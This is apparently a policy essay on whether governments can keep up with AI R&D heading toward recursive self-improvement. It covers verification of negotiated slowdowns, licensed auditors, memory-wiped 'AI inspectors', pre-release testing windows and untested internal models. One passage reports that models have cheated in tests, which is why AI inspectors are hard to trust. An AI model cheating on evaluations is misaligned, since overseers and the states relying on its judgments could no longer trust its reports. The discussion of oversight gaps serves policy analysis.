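In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Some observers think institutions have little chance of keeping up without such pacing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that "we are running out of time" and that the laboratories could still stop, either by choice or because somebody makes them. He says a simple extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away.

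If he is right, a five-year building plan will finish far too late, and even if he is off by several years, the plan leaves little margin. The extrapolation is very uncertain, since nobody knows whether faster progress on benchmarks will carry over to work that needs judgement, such as choosing research directions. But a government can't wait to find out, because most of the steps have to start years before anyone needs the result.

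A negotiated slowdown would still need verification. A government can order its own companies to slow down and rely on its courts to enforce the order, but if it wants a rival to slow down too, it has to check that the rival has done so. IFP says that a reliable agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. It warns that "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing unless verification improves. So anyone who favours a negotiated slowdown has an even stronger reason to pay for inspectors and equipment now.

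The more optimistic view is that governments can close the gap with hiring, contractors and AI. Hiring works reasonably well. If time horizons double every four months, they would grow about tenfold in the 13 months that Britain needed to publish its first results, far less than the 512-fold growth during a three-year law.

Contractors could add people faster still. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a bill that would have the American testing centre license private auditors and require leading developers to hire one. The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, not only whether it followed its own rules. But the bill's current text doesn't force companies to act on the auditors' advice. Contractors also recruit from the same small pool of experts as governments, so at first some of their hiring would move experts between employers without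 adding new ones.

AI can do some of the verification work. The IAEA increasingly uses it to analyse surveillance data, according to the Stimson Center. IFP suggests "AI inspectors", trusted systems that would read a rival's secret records, report only whether the rival had broken the agreement, and then have their memory wiped. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, compared with 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that serve its models. Monitoring is close to what an inspectorate needs, but people would still have to check the agents' work, since they failed about a fifth of the time.

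AI has so far been much less help with designing new tests, which go out of date faster than any other part of verification. METR asked models to invent AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI inspectors are also hard to trust, because models have cheated in tests and neither the United States nor China would accept a judgment from a system that the other had trained on its own. They are therefore more promising for sorting through records than for deciding whether a state has broken its commitments.

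If governments paid for more staff, contractors and AI, they could probably bring chip counting, record checks and incident investigation up to date within a few years. The same spending wouldn't guarantee up-to-date tests of the newest models, because a developer can always finish a model before outsiders have finished testing the last one. A law that made the final test part of the release timetable, as suggested earlier for GPT-5.5, would be a much narrower kind of slowdown.

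METR says that one of its evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks. A four-week wait is less than a quarter of the time it takes for time horizons to double, so the best public model would have a time horizon about 15 per cent shorter than without the wait. That is a small sacrifice for the chance to test a final version and its safeguards.

A rule about release would not cover models that a company uses only for its own research. METR learned that Anthropic had three such models, which finished training between July and October 2026. Requiring tests before internal use would close this gap, but companies would resist that more strongly than a release rule, because their researchers now depend on these tools. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing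 power.
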